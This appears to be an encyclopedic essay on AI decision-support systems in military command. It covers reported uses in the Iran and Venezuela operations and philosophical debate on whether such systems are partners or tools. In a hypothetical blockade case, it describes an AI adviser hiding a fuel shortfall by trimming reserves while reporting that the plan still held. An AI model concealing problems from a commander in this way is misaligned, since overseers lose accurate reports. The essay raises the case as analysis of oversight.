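# AI advisers in military command: tool or partner, and what follows for authority and responsibility

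## What does an adviser to a commander do, and which of these tasks do AI systems now perform?

AI advisers in military command are AI systems that produce machine advice, meaning forecasts, options, rankings and recommendations, for commanders and the political leaders above them. The word "adviser" describes what people use the system for and does not imply that it is a partner or anything like a person. Most AI advisers belong to the broader class of decision-support systems, which inform a human decision but do not carry it out. Autonomous weapons, by contrast, select and attack targets once a human has switched them on.

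The arrival of these systems in headquarters raises three questions. The first is whether a commander and an AI system can work out a plan as partners, the way two officers do, or whether the commander only ever uses the system, however well it converses. The second is whether a machine's output deserves the same trust, or the same kind of trust, as a human adviser's counsel, which is advice from a person who holds a recognised role as adviser and whom others can hold to account for it. The third is who really decides, and who bears the blame, when a commander follows the machine nearly every time.

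### Command and the staff

Command is primarily a legal relation. *The Officer at Work*, a chapter of a handbook for American officers (Swain and Pierce, 2017), defines it as the authority that a person in military service lawfully exercises over subordinates "by virtue of rank or assignment". The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine* describes command and control as the authority and direction that "a properly designated commander" exercises over the forces given to that commander for a mission. Neither definition mentions superior knowledge. A colonel on the staff may have the better plan but still has to persuade the general, because only the general holds command authority, the recognised right to decide and to give orders that others must obey. However, the commander also has an intellectual role, and according to the chapter "must be the controlling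 head" of the force, whatever its size.

No commander can take in everything that bears on a decision, which is why staffs exist, according to an article in War on the Rocks, an American online magazine on defence. Intelligence changes by the hour, units run short of fuel, and decisions keep arriving from other headquarters. Armies cope by dividing the work among sections that each follow one part of the situation and pass judgments to the commander. The Australian Defence Force's *ADF-P-0 Command* (2024) lists helping subordinate commanders as a staff task alongside supporting the commander.

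Each staff section keeps a running estimate, an assessment of its own field that it revises as news comes in. The section turns data, such as "the brigade holds 200,000 litres of diesel", into an estimate the commander can use, such as "the brigade can advance for two days and must then halt for one". According to War on the Rocks, the US Army found that commanders often leave a briefing still not knowing enough to decide, because their staffs have shown them raw figures.

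*Joint Planning Process (JPP)*, a commercial digest of doctrine from The Lightning Press, lists seven steps that American planners working across the services follow when a mission arrives: planning initiation, mission analysis, course-of-action development, analysis and wargaming, comparison, approval, and the writing of the plan or order. A course of action is one complete option for reaching the objective, including who moves where, when, and with what support. The staff drafts several. In wargaming, officers play each one through against the enemy's likely responses and note where it fails. They compare the remaining options on criteria such as speed, risk and expected losses, and usually recommend one. The commander may accept it, change it, merge it with another or tell the staff to start again. The staff's work is only advice until the commander approves a course of action, which others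 must then carry out.

Staff officers still have influence, since a commander mostly chooses among the courses of action they present. In *Joint Planning*, which replaced the 2011 American doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff require the large regional and functional headquarters to send decision-makers multiple feasible options and identify the operational and strategic risks.

### Levels of decision

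Military writers sort decisions into three levels. Tactical decisions concern a particular fight. Operational decisions arrange many fights, and the movement and supply between them, into a campaign. Strategic decisions cover whether to fight, for what ends and with what overall means. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, the decision about whether to attack, and for what purpose, was strategic. Choosing the order in which to hit air defences, missile sites and ships over the following weeks was operational, and deciding how one aircraft should approach one launcher was tactical.

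Military advisers do different work at different levels. At the operational level, as The Lightning Press' *Joint Planning* summarises the doctrine, planners translate national guidance into specific activities. At the strategic level, they give the President and the Secretary of Defense courses of action with probable outcomes, costs and risks. The Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the principal military adviser to both, may also advise on the objectives themselves, but has no command over the armed forces under American law. A staff officer in a field headquarters advises a commander on how to carry out a mission already assigned. The Chairman advises civilians who are still deciding what the mission should be, who may not share a soldier's training, and who will consider military advice alongside that of diplomats and lawyers.

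The two jobs also differ in how soon anyone learns whether the advice was good. Staff can check a fuel estimate within days, but it may take years to judge advice that a war will achieve its purpose, and even then people disagree because so much else has changed.

### How the systems produce advice

Data platforms gather reports from many places and put them on one screen. The main American example is the Maven Smart System, which Palantir developed. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) lists intelligence reports, drone video, satellite imagery and maps among the feeds Maven combines. *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* (Manson, 2026) puts the number of data sources above 150, based on officers' public statements. Some of this is ordinary database work, and some is pattern recognition, in which a model trained on many labelled images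 marks a shape in a new image as a probable launcher.

A large language model is an AI system that developers train on large bodies of text and that answers in ordinary language. During training, a program adjusts billions of numerical settings until the model predicts well which token, a word or a piece of one, comes next. Further training steers it toward following instructions. In use, the model takes in a request, often together with documents that a search program has fetched, and generates its answer one token at a time. Nothing in that procedure guarantees that a fluent sentence is a true one; engineers call the invented ones hallucinations. Fetching documents first helps. The Department of War, in *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025), claimed that a link to Google Search "dramatically reduces" the risk, and gave no figure. (Department of War is the Trump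 administration's name for the Defense Department.)

An agent is a model connected to software that lets it carry out tasks by running a search, reading the result and choosing the next step until it has finished. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) cites a 2025 argument against relying on agents by Vishal Sikka, a former executive of the software company SAP. He argued that a language model performs a limited number of operations per token, however hard the question, so it cannot reliably answer a question that needs more computation than its tokens allow. This applies most directly to a model working alone. An agent can avoid part of this limit by passing the arithmetic to a conventional program, but someone still has to check that it gave the program the right problem.

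### Four kinds of machine advice

Machine advice comes in four kinds. The examples below imagine a commander who has to bring a brigade ashore.

| Kind | What the commander learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | What the available material contains | "Nine reports since Monday put two of the port's five cranes out of action." |
| Forecast | What will probably happen | "The port has a 70 per cent chance of reopening within ten days." |
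| Option | What the commander could do | "Land on the northern beach and bring fuel ashore by barge." |
| Recommendation | What the commander should do | "Use the northern beach; do not wait for the port." |

An officer can check a summary against the documents, and an option against the tide tables and the number of barges. A recommendation is harder to check because it contains a judgment about what matters, in this case that ten days are worth more than the safety of a harbour. These kinds of advice also overlap. Whoever writes a summary has to choose what to leave out, and a ranked list of options works as a recommendation whenever a busy reader reads only the first few.

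Summarizing is the most basic of these tasks, and AI is now widely used for it. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* quotes the head of a Pentagon task force on an AI agent that cut the time needed to write a spot report (a short account of an event) from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. Terrill reports that the Marine Corps has replaced its manual process for situation reports with a Maven application.

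Forecasts are much less prominent in the official descriptions, and soldiers have old reasons to be wary of them. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, retells a story that he admits is apocryphal. In the story, Pentagon officials in 1967 fed a computer the numbers of ships, tanks, helicopters and guns and asked when the United States would win in Vietnam. The computer answered, "You won in 1965". Gallitelli concludes that counts of equipment leave out the will to fight and the enemy's reactions.

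Software that drafts options is more developed. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes trials of COA-GPT, an experimental system that helps soldiers draft courses of action. In a planning sprint at Nellis Air Force Base, another system produced courses of action in under a minute.

### What armed forces use at the end of 2026

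Most American military staff can use AI through GenAI.mil, a website that the Department of War opened in December 2025 with a version of Google's Gemini. The site handles controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. On 31 August 2026 the department added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok, from Elon Musk's company. Fortune (2026) reports the department's count of 1.7 million users in a workforce of three million, but this figure does not show how often they log in or what they use the site for.

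The Department of War says ChatGPT Mil is for "document-heavy unclassified work", including planning, policy, logistics and administration. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) had earlier listed summarising policy documents, drafting contracts, generating reports and supporting planning. Most of this is summary and drafting, though some of it could involve proposing options. On what remains with humans, officials from both organisations told Nextgov on background that they did not want the platform's models used in combat (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026), though they were unnamed and were stating a preference rather than a published rule.

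Agent Network, which the Department of War launched in June 2026, comes much closer to a commander's decisions. *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and produce "clearly presented options for commanders within seconds". Its developers include Palantir and a smaller firm, Lumbra. The department states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Taken literally, this rules out agents that make the decision but still allows them to rank the options or favour one. The department does not state in the announcement whether they do.

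Agent Network's purpose may also have shifted slightly. According to a summary by Fudan University in Shanghai, the January 2026 strategy that set up the project intended it for campaign planning, battle management and decision support. The June announcement adds targeting and leaves out campaign planning, although the wording of a press release is weak evidence of a change. The department promises rigorous testing and oversight. Defense One reports that an unnamed intelligence security official outside the programme said keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge.

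Maven is older and more widely used in operations. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" analysis systems, and every Marine Corps command has been able to get access since October. NATO bought its own version in 2025 for the command that runs the alliance's operations. War on the Rocks reports that Chinese procurement documents present AI decision support partly as a remedy for perceived weaknesses in the officer corps. These documents describe what the buyers want, so they are little evidence of what Chinese headquarters have working.

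### Venezuela and Iran

There is only thin evidence that American forces used a language model in the raid of 3 January 2026 that captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal, in a report republished by To Vima (2026), cited unnamed people who said the forces used Anthropic's model Claude through the company's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic would not comment on any specific operation, and the Defense Department declined to comment. Reuters, in *US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports* (2026), could not immediately verify the story. Neither report describes what Claude did, so both are as consistent with summarising documents as with planning the raid.

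More is on record about the use of AI against Iran. DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said publicly in March that AI tools were sifting data for his leaders and that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. He did not name the systems. His spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, told Manson that the tools first screen incoming data so that human analysts can concentrate on higher-level analysis and verification.

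*US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (Anews, 2026) reports that two people familiar with the process told the Washington Post that Maven, with Claude inside it, proposed hundreds of targets, supplied coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Guardian added that the system recommends particular weapons, according to The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. Hawkins describes filtering, which is close to summarising, whereas the unnamed sources describe ranking and recommending. Both descriptions can be true, because Hawkins's denial that the tools make targeting decisions does not rule out that they propose targets.

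In June the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, stated under oath in a court filing that Maven had enabled American forces to strike 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and he praised the efficiency that Grok made possible. Air Force Times notes that he did not explain how operators used Grok. He had reason to make Grok sound important, because he was supporting the government's effort to end a lawsuit against a power plant that supplies Grok's data centres. Claude was also in the system. According to the AFP report that Space War carried as *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran*, the government had to acknowledge in March that forces were still using Claude in the war, despite a ban that followed a dispute with Anthropic. It remains unclear what each model contributed to the strikes on those 2,000 targets.

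The men in charge do not agree on what to call these systems. Hawkins told Manson, "That is exactly what they are, tools." Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had earlier written to the whole workforce at the launch of GenAI.mil that AI "should be your teammate", though he called it a tool in the next sentence. Lopez quotes the message in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*.

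The reported work of AI systems in Iran is tactical and operational. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that these systems do not address whether more and faster strikes lead to strategic success. The campaign had hit 13,000 targets within a month. By July, according to unnamed sources, Cooper was warning Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still striking at American forces in the region. Feldstein is one outside observer, and wars go badly for many reasons unrelated to software. But his point fits the published accounts, official and anonymous, none of which places an AI system in the discussion of whether to start the war. ChatGPT Mil could come closer to such discussions, because its official uses include policy work, though only on unclassified material,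 and a paper on its way to a secretary can contain a machine's summary that isn't identified as one.

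## What would make an AI system a partner rather than a tool?

People often disagree about whether the same military AI software is a tool or a teammate. A partner, unlike a tool, can take part in what philosophers call joint action, in which two or more agents act together with linked intentions rather than one using another. An example from the philosopher John Searle, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, shows why behaviour alone does not identify joint action. When rain starts in a park, picnickers each run to the one shelter. On another day, dancers make the same movements as part of an outdoor performance. Only the dancers act together, and Searle locates the difference in what they intend. An AI adviser raises the same difficulty, because the transcript of a planning session with a machine may read just like one with an officer.

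### A blockade planned over four days

In a hypothetical case, a government orders an admiral to plan a naval blockade, which uses warships to stop vessels from entering or leaving an enemy's ports. Her AI adviser is a large language model working as an agent. It can look up ship positions, fuel levels, charts and weather. Its software records the planning and gives the model that record each morning.

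On Monday the admiral sets the goal of stopping the enemy's oil exports for ninety days while letting food and medicine through. The adviser produces three courses of action. On Tuesday she rejects a patrol line within range of shore-based missiles. The adviser moves the line and, without being asked, moves the refuelling points to match. On Wednesday a supply ship breaks down, and the adviser reports that fuel will now run out on day 61 and proposes two remedies. That night the contractor replaces the model with a newer version. On Thursday the government adds a demand for the release of captured sailors, and the admiral reworks the plan with the adviser.

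Suppose the system does all of this well. Errors would not help to distinguish a tool from a partner, because a system that miscounted the fuel would be bad as either.

### Bratman's conditions

In 1992, the philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of what he called shared cooperative activity. Hoffman (2003), in *A Reading of Michael E. Bratman's Shared Cooperative Activity*, lists its three features. The first is mutual responsiveness, which means that each party follows what the other plans and does, and adjusts to it. The second is commitment to the joint activity, which means that each intends the whole activity to happen, not just their own part. The third is commitment to mutual support, which means that each is ready to help the other with the other's part.

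Bratman also had to explain which states of mind produce these features. Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, reconstructs the reasoning with two people cooking dinner. It is not enough that each intends that they cook dinner, since one cook could achieve that by grabbing the other's hands and chopping the vegetables with them. Each must therefore intend that they cook by way of the other's intention as well as his own. Even then, one cook might plan to add water to the pan while the other secretly swaps the water for wine. So each must also intend that their detailed plans, which Bratman calls sub-plans, fit together. Writing J for the activity, two people share an intention to J if and only if:

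1. each intends that they J;
2. each intends that they J because of both intentions, and through sub-plans that mesh;
3. all of this is common knowledge between them.

Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, adds that, other things being equal, each person's intention persists if and only if the other's does. He claims that his conditions are sufficient for acting together, but he leaves open whether they are necessary and allows that other psychological mechanisms might serve the same function. An AI system that failed one of the conditions could therefore still be a partner, although anyone who claimed so would have to explain what served that function instead.

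The blockade adviser meets the condition of mutual responsiveness, at least in its behaviour. It redraws a patrol line when the admiral rejects it, and she changes her schedule when it reports a fuel shortage. But responsiveness alone is not enough for partnership. Bratman uses an example from fellow philosopher Margaret Gilbert, in which strangers walking alongside each other on a crowded pavement adjust to one another at every step without walking together.

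The plans mesh too, since the refuelling points follow the patrol line. But meshing is an achievement only when two parties have plans that might conflict, as the cooks did, and the blockade has only the admiral's plan, which the adviser edits. An agent does plan steps for its own work, such as which database to search first, and for those steps it meets the condition in a small way.

It is harder to say whether the adviser has any commitment to the joint activity. The best argument that it does comes from Bratman's own theory of how individuals plan, which identifies an intention by its role in planning. If Bratman plans to visit his sister in Boston, he has to work out how to get there, he rules out conflicting options such as a ticket to Paris, and he tends not to reconsider unless he learns something new. The ninety-day goal in the adviser's instructions plays the same role. It led to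 the calculation about fuel, it excludes a patrol line that would let tankers through, and it stays in place from day to day. If anything that plays this role is an intention, the adviser has something like an intention that the plan be complete.

That is still different from an intention that the admiral and the adviser complete it together. When the contractor swaps the model on Wednesday night, the new version takes in the notes and planning resumes without anyone feeling that a colleague has left. If a staff officer were replaced overnight by a stranger, the admiral would have a new partner and would want to know what had happened to the old one. The adviser's goal also persists for as long as it stays in the instructions, even if the admiral's own intentions change. So the adviser only appears to be committed to the joint activity, and has something closer to a commitment to the plan.

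The adviser's commitment to mutual support is also mostly an appearance. It offered remedies for the broken supply ship before the admiral asked, as a good colleague would. But in another headquarters, the same software might be helping a logistics officer take the admiral's remaining supply ship for his own operation, just as thoroughly. A human planner who worked for both would have a conflict of interest and would have to declare or hide it.

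The AI adviser does not meet the condition of common knowledge. The admiral's only evidence that it has an intention is its output, which is likely to include phrases such as "our plan" whether or not the intention exists.

Taking orders does not by itself disqualify an AI adviser as a partner. Shapiro points out that Bratman's theory covers duets and house-painting, where neither party has authority over the other. If unequal authority ruled out partnership, no staff officer could be a commander's partner either. Shapiro adds that many people in large undertakings, such as conscripts in a war, do not share the goal but clearly do work together, so he concludes that the theory needs revising. Conscripts who do not care about the war still intend to do as their officers tell them, for pay or from fear of prison, and others can hold them to it. This weakens the case for counting an AI adviser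 as one more participant who does not care about the war.

### Gilbert's joint commitment

In Margaret Gilbert's account, an activity is shared because the participants hold one another to their parts in it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes her best-known example, in which Jack and Sue are walking together and Jack goes so fast that Sue cannot keep up. Sue is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert infers that Jack has an obligation to Sue in particular to keep pace with her, and that this obligation comes from a joint commitment. People enter a joint commitment by openly expressing their readiness to each other, and none of them can cancel it alone. A brief exchange such as "Want to?" and "Sure" can be enough, as in a similar example in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Gilbert does not think the obligation is moral in the ordinary sense. She holds that it exists even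 between two raiders sacking a village, and even when one partner has coerced the other into joining.

Suppose Thursday's version of the plan omits the exemption for medicine without notice. If a staff officer had dropped it, the admiral could demand an explanation and he would owe her one. If the AI adviser dropped it, she can type an angry question and it will generate an apology, but to fix the problem she has to correct the instructions or call the contractor. If anyone owes her an explanation, it is the contractor or the officer who should have checked the plan.

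The adviser must also be entitled to complain about how the admiral treats it. A staff officer may fairly complain if the admiral discards four days of his work without a word. Developers could make an AI adviser display a complaint when she closes its window, but she would have broken no agreement with it. The AI adviser therefore fails Gilbert's test in both directions. A system that can owe nothing may also be unable to give anyone an assurance, which matters when its advice replaces human counsel.

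Bratman disputes Gilbert's theory, arguing that obligations often accompany joint action but are not essential to it. The members of a string quartet could all insist that they owed each other nothing and still play together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many philosophers also find it too strong to say that no one may leave a joint action without the others' agreement. That rule is plainly too strong for a headquarters, where command authority allows the admiral to reassign an officer without his agreement. The officer cannot refuse, but he can still ask why, and he can object if she blames him for work she took away. Gilbert's test therefore fits a military staff best if we drop the rule about leaving and keep the standing to rebuke.

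### Requirements for a team player

Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use looser tests because they want to design better systems. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two basic properties: users must be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it easily. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) sets out four requirements for joint activity among people, then considers how far machines could meet them.

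| Requirement in Klein and colleagues | Meaning | The blockade adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Basic Compact | An agreement, often unspoken, to work toward shared goals and to give notice before dropping out | Appears to meet it. It can report that a search has failed, but it did not agree to anything. |
| Mutual predictability | Each can foresee what the other will do | Meets it in part. The admiral learns its habits by Wednesday and has to start again with the new version on Thursday. |
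| Mutual directability | Each can change what the other does as priorities shift | Meets it about as well as a staff officer. She redirects it in a sentence, and it can influence her only by advice. |
| Common ground | Shared knowledge and assumptions, which the parties repair when they slip | Meets it for whatever is in the record. It misses what the minister told her by telephone. |

Common ground takes effort even among people. Klein and colleagues watched an army exercise in which an important event appeared on the shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called the man to make sure. An AI adviser that received the same update would give him no better sign of whether it had registered the event's importance, unless its designers had built one in.

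A machine that compensates for a problem can also keep people from noticing it. In an example from aviation, automation compensates for ice on a wing without alerting the crew until it nears its limit, and the pilots then take over too late or unprepared. The blockade adviser could similarly mask a fuel problem by trimming the reserve each time a ship burned more than planned and reporting that the plan still held. The admiral would then learn of the problem only when there was no reserve left. Designers usually add an alarm at a fixed threshold, but Klein and colleagues note that such alarms tend to go off too early or too late.

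Klein and colleagues judged in 2004 that no automation, existing or in prospect, could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They imagined that future machines might be team members in the way a young child or a novice can be, taking words literally and missing nuance. Part of that comparison no longer holds for the language models of 2026, because an admiral can clear up a misunderstanding with one in ordinary conversation. But Klein and colleagues also required an agent to accept the joint goal and to signal when it is unwilling to go on. Developers train models to refuse some requests, and a refusal resembles a colleague dropping out with fair notice, though the model may equally be following the developer's rule without being unwilling.

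*Human-AI Teaming* (2021), a National Academies study for the U.S. Air Force Research Laboratory, describes AI both as a tool in which the military is investing and as something that has to work well as a teammate. The committee found value in treating human and machine as a team because this draws attention to communication and coordination, but it thought the human should generally have authority. It expected such teams to do better than humans or AI alone only if the humans could understand and predict the system, trust it to the right degree, make accurate decisions with its input and control it in time. All four conditions concern what the human can do, so a machine that intends nothing could still be part of a team that meets them. An engineer may therefore reasonably call the machine a teammate while a philosopher denies that it is a partner.

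### The case for a partner

William Barry and Blair Wilcox go further in an article for the Army War College (2024), claiming that their AI-enabled strategic adviser, which speaks through an avatar, "is a partner, not a tool". They mean that it adapts to the people it works with, asks them questions and helps them think better than they would alone. In a wargame for 23 two-star generals, one participant asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The system calculated about six hours and recommended ways to ease the move, and a Marine Corps officer then proposed a change to the plan.

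Barry also took the system into a seminar, where he at first hid it behind his laptop and consulted it before speaking. By the third lesson, the class demanded to see it. In the sixth, the instructor asked it for the day's three main takeaways. It drew two from that day's discussion and one from the course material. While writing them on the board, the instructor noticed two principles the system had missed and one that needed clarifying.

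On the most persuasive reading of Barry and Wilcox, partnership lies in the exchange. The instructor reached the fuller list by reacting to the machine's shorter one. Two officers who improve a plan by arguing over it are partners in much the same way, and people don't examine their intentions before calling them partners. The evidence is thin, though. Barry spent ten years developing the system, and the article offers anecdotes without comparing the seminar to a similar one that didn't use it. Such an exchange also may not be enough for partnership, since an instructor can learn by correcting a flawed textbook. The seminar does suggest that the system could keep track of a long conversation among several people, which is a large part of what human-factors researchers mean by common ground.

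In *Human-Machine Teaming’s Shared Cognition Changes How War is Made* (2025), published by the British defence institute RUSI, Peter Layton argues that human and machine share cognition, even though the machine's thinking is nothing like a human's, and that together they make up a new kind of actor in war. His case does not depend on the exchange between them being helpful. In his view, AI is not passionate, creative or politically minded, and it pulls the team toward what it can measure. A program can tally destroyed tanks far more easily than an enemy commander's panic, so Layton expects human-machine teams to prefer wars of attrition to wars of manoeuvre. He suggests that Ukraine's turn to positional fighting in 2023 may have owed something to Delta, its decision-support system, but he admits that nobody can prove it. A change of that size has many other possible causes.

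His worry also applies to the blockade. An adviser that can count the tankers turned back, but not the minds changed in the enemy's cabinet, might gradually make turning back tankers the aim of the admiral's plan. A commander who thought of the system as a passive instrument could miss this. But this influence would not make the system a partner, since a map that shows roads and leaves out swamps also shapes a campaign without taking part in the planning. Layton even gives a reason to doubt that the machine could be a full partner. He accepts the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's definition of war as force that compels an enemy to do one's will, and he thinks that AI arguably cannot understand human will. If he is right, it is hard to see how the machine could intend the team's goal.

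### An extension of the commander's mind

A middle view treats the AI as part of how the commander thinks, rather than as a second party or a separate instrument. In *Human-AI Cognitive Teaming* (2024), the philosopher Karina Vold argues that AI can improve cognitive resources such as memory, planning and mind-modelling (working out what other people think) in leaders who are deciding whether to use force. Although the title refers to teaming, these resources belong to the human. Vold also warns that leaders may come to rely on the systems too much, and she has since made more specific proposals for commanders.

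A stronger version of this idea is the philosopher Andy Clark's theory of the extended mind, which holds that something outside the skull, such as a notebook that its owner always consults, can be part of the owner's mind. The sociologist Harry Collins accepts the theory with a reservation in *Keeping the Collectivity in Mind?*, which he wrote with Clark and Shrager. He argues that a person's relation to such supports is lopsided, so the self is not just the sum of the parts. Clark concedes that the relation is lopsided.

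Treating the adviser as an extension of the admiral's mind fits much of its work on the blockade. She cannot hold ninety days of fuel figures in her head, so a reliable record of them extends her memory. This view also removes the difficulty about the machine's commitment, because the only intentions involved are hers. It works less well when the adviser proposes something she had never considered, such as leaving one port open so that the enemy can back down without humiliation. Unlike her memory, the adviser can produce arguments against her view, and its proposal is not her own thought until she has weighed it. She might also hesitate to call the adviser part of her mind if a contractor can replace it overnight.

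A 2025 post by the Internet Governance Project likewise prefers augmentation to teaming. Its author objects that talk of human-AI teams treats the two as symmetric, and argues that soldiers have always used new equipment to do more themselves. He makes an exception for strategy, where he thinks AI can neither replace human strategists nor meaningfully augment them, because it has no theory of mind and only mimics an understanding of deterrence. This contradicts Vold on mind-modelling, but Vold's position is logically stronger, since a chess manual has no theory of mind and still helps a player anticipate an opponent. Only evidence could show whether AI advisers help leaders anticipate an enemy, and the author argues from the nature of strategy instead.

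### The imitation argument

Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, "war"*, think that talk of increasingly human AI rests on an illusion. They define AI as the capacity of machines to imitate aspects of intelligent human behaviour. They grant that language models have passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation, but argue that a model only appears to deliberate, exercise judgement, understand its own words and reflect on them. In their view, it predicts which symbol is likely to come next, and its designers did not build it to seek the truth. They therefore argue that models make things up all the time, not just sometimes as critics usually complain, and that the result sometimes happens to match reality.

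Erskine and Miller worry that leaders under this illusion, who take the output for a reasoned, even ethical, judgement, will be readier to follow it. The illusion adds to automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking. Leaders may also come to see the machine as able to bear responsibility, and feel less responsible themselves.

The better performance of systems in late 2026 does not refute this argument, since Erskine and Miller already accept that the imitation is convincing. Agent Network's promise of options within seconds is a claim about output and speed, and a flawless imitation would still be an imitation. But Erskine and Miller's remark that models always make things up no longer describes every system in a headquarters. Suppose the blockade adviser passes the ships' fuel reports to an ordinary calculating program and relays the answer. If it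 reports that fuel will run out on day 61, it is right because of the reports and the arithmetic, not by accident. The remark fits better when a model answers from its training alone, for example about the motives of the enemy's president.

Neither side has proved its case about whether these models understand. Saying that a model predicts the next symbol describes its output but does not explain how it predicts well. A model that reliably predicts the last line of unfamiliar fuel calculations may do so by carrying them out. Erskine and Miller would still need to show that no process of this kind could amount to understanding. A good plan is not enough to show understanding either, because a model trained on thousands of staff papers could write one by following familiar patterns. A better test would be to give the model a situation that those patterns do not fit and check whether the plan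 changes sensibly.

Erskine and Miller's argument is strongest on commitment, and more capable models do little to weaken it. A successor to the blockade adviser might plan better than any admiral and understand, in any sense of the word, what a blockade is. It would still not have agreed to anything, and the admiral would still have nobody to rebuke when the medicine exemption disappeared. People, too, take on obligations to colleagues by agreeing to do things, not by being clever. A leader who said that the machine had decided could therefore be making an excuse even if the machine had understood the decision.

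### Collaboration with a product

Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson object to the language of partnership because AI systems are products that people design and sell. In *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), they argue that the idea of collaboration assumes the parties have similar status, or at least behave as if they do. They suggest that respect for human dignity and openness about what the product is may require a sharp line between real and faux peers. Similar status has more to do with whether both parties can form comparable kinds of intentions than with equal rank, since a lieutenant can collaborate with an admiral.

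Their objection is strongest where designers have a reason to make a product seem like a peer. Barry and Wilcox openly describe their avatar's social component as critical to overcoming people's reluctance to adopt it. A friendly manner is not evidence of fellowship if a developer added it to win officers over. But being shaped by someone else does not alone disqualify the adviser, since drill sergeants shape recruits for a purpose and the recruits are still real peers. Recruits, however, can accept or reject that purpose for themselves, a capacity the adviser has not shown.

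### One status or several properties

Much of this disagreement comes from treating partnership as a single status that a system either has or lacks. Even among humans, responsiveness, shared aims and obligations can occur separately. Strangers on a pavement respond to each other without sharing an aim. The members of Bratman's quartet share an aim but deny that they owe each other anything. Shapiro's conscripts have duties to an army whose goal they may not share. An AI adviser adds a new combination, since it can be highly responsive and greatly influence a plan while owing nobody anything.

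Which properties of an AI system matter depends on the practical question. People who design screens and train officers need to know whether the officers can predict and redirect the system. A commander deciding how many independent checks to order needs to know how strongly the system's output shapes her plan. An inquiry into the missing medicine exemption needs to find someone who owed the admiral an explanation, and the adviser's skill at conversation does not help identify that person.

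Calling a system a partner may lead people who have seen some of these properties to assume it has the rest. An admiral who has found the adviser quick and obliging for three days may expect it to speak up if something important goes missing. A staff officer would speak up because he shared the aim or knew she would hold him to account, but the AI adviser will do so only if its training, instructions and data lead it to. The word "tool" can mislead too, since a commander may not expect a tool to change what she is trying to achieve. If she thinks of the system as an extension of her mind, she may mistake a contractor's product for her own judgement.

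Engineers can supply some of what an AI system lacks as a partner. They can keep the same model throughout an operation, make it report a shrinking reserve and have it show which statements come from documents. They cannot in the same way give it the standing to have obligations and make complaints, because that standing depends partly on whether other people recognise it. An armed force would have to accept that an officer can wrong a system, and would need a way to hold the system to its word other than repairing it.

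## How does a machine's advice differ from a human adviser's counsel?

The sentence "Use the northern beach; do not wait for the port" could be a general's order, a colonel's advice or output from an AI system. The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), warned that wording alone does not distinguish command from counsel, because people use "do this" for both. In his account, someone who commands expects the hearer to act only because the speaker wills it, whereas someone who gives counsel offers reasons based on the hearer's own benefit.

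Hobbes argues that a person can have a duty to obey a command but never a duty to take counsel, since whoever ignores good counsel suffers for it himself. That reasoning suits a private person better than a general, because soldiers bear much of the harm when a general ignores good counsel. Hobbes adds that counsel becomes a command if the hearer has covenanted to follow it. A machine's recommendation expresses no will that anyone could obey. It could gain the force of an order if a general told the staff to carry out whatever option the system ranked highest, but the staff would then be obeying the general.

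Hobbes thought that a ruler who asks for counsel cannot fairly punish the counsellor for giving it, because asking permits the counsellor to say what he thinks best. The ruler may still interrupt him and examine his reasons. Unlike an AI adviser, a human adviser needs this protection because he has reason to fear an angry ruler.

### Hobbes's good counsellor

According to Hobbes, a good counsellor has no interests that conflict with those of the person he advises. Hobbes compared a ruler's counsellors to a person's memory and reasoning, but he saw one great difference. People learn from objects that have no passions, whereas counsellors often have private ends that make their advice suspect. An AI system has no private ends, but it may still fail Hobbes's condition. A company chose its training material, rewarded some answers over others and wrote its standing instructions, so its output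 can lean in a direction that nobody in the headquarters chose.

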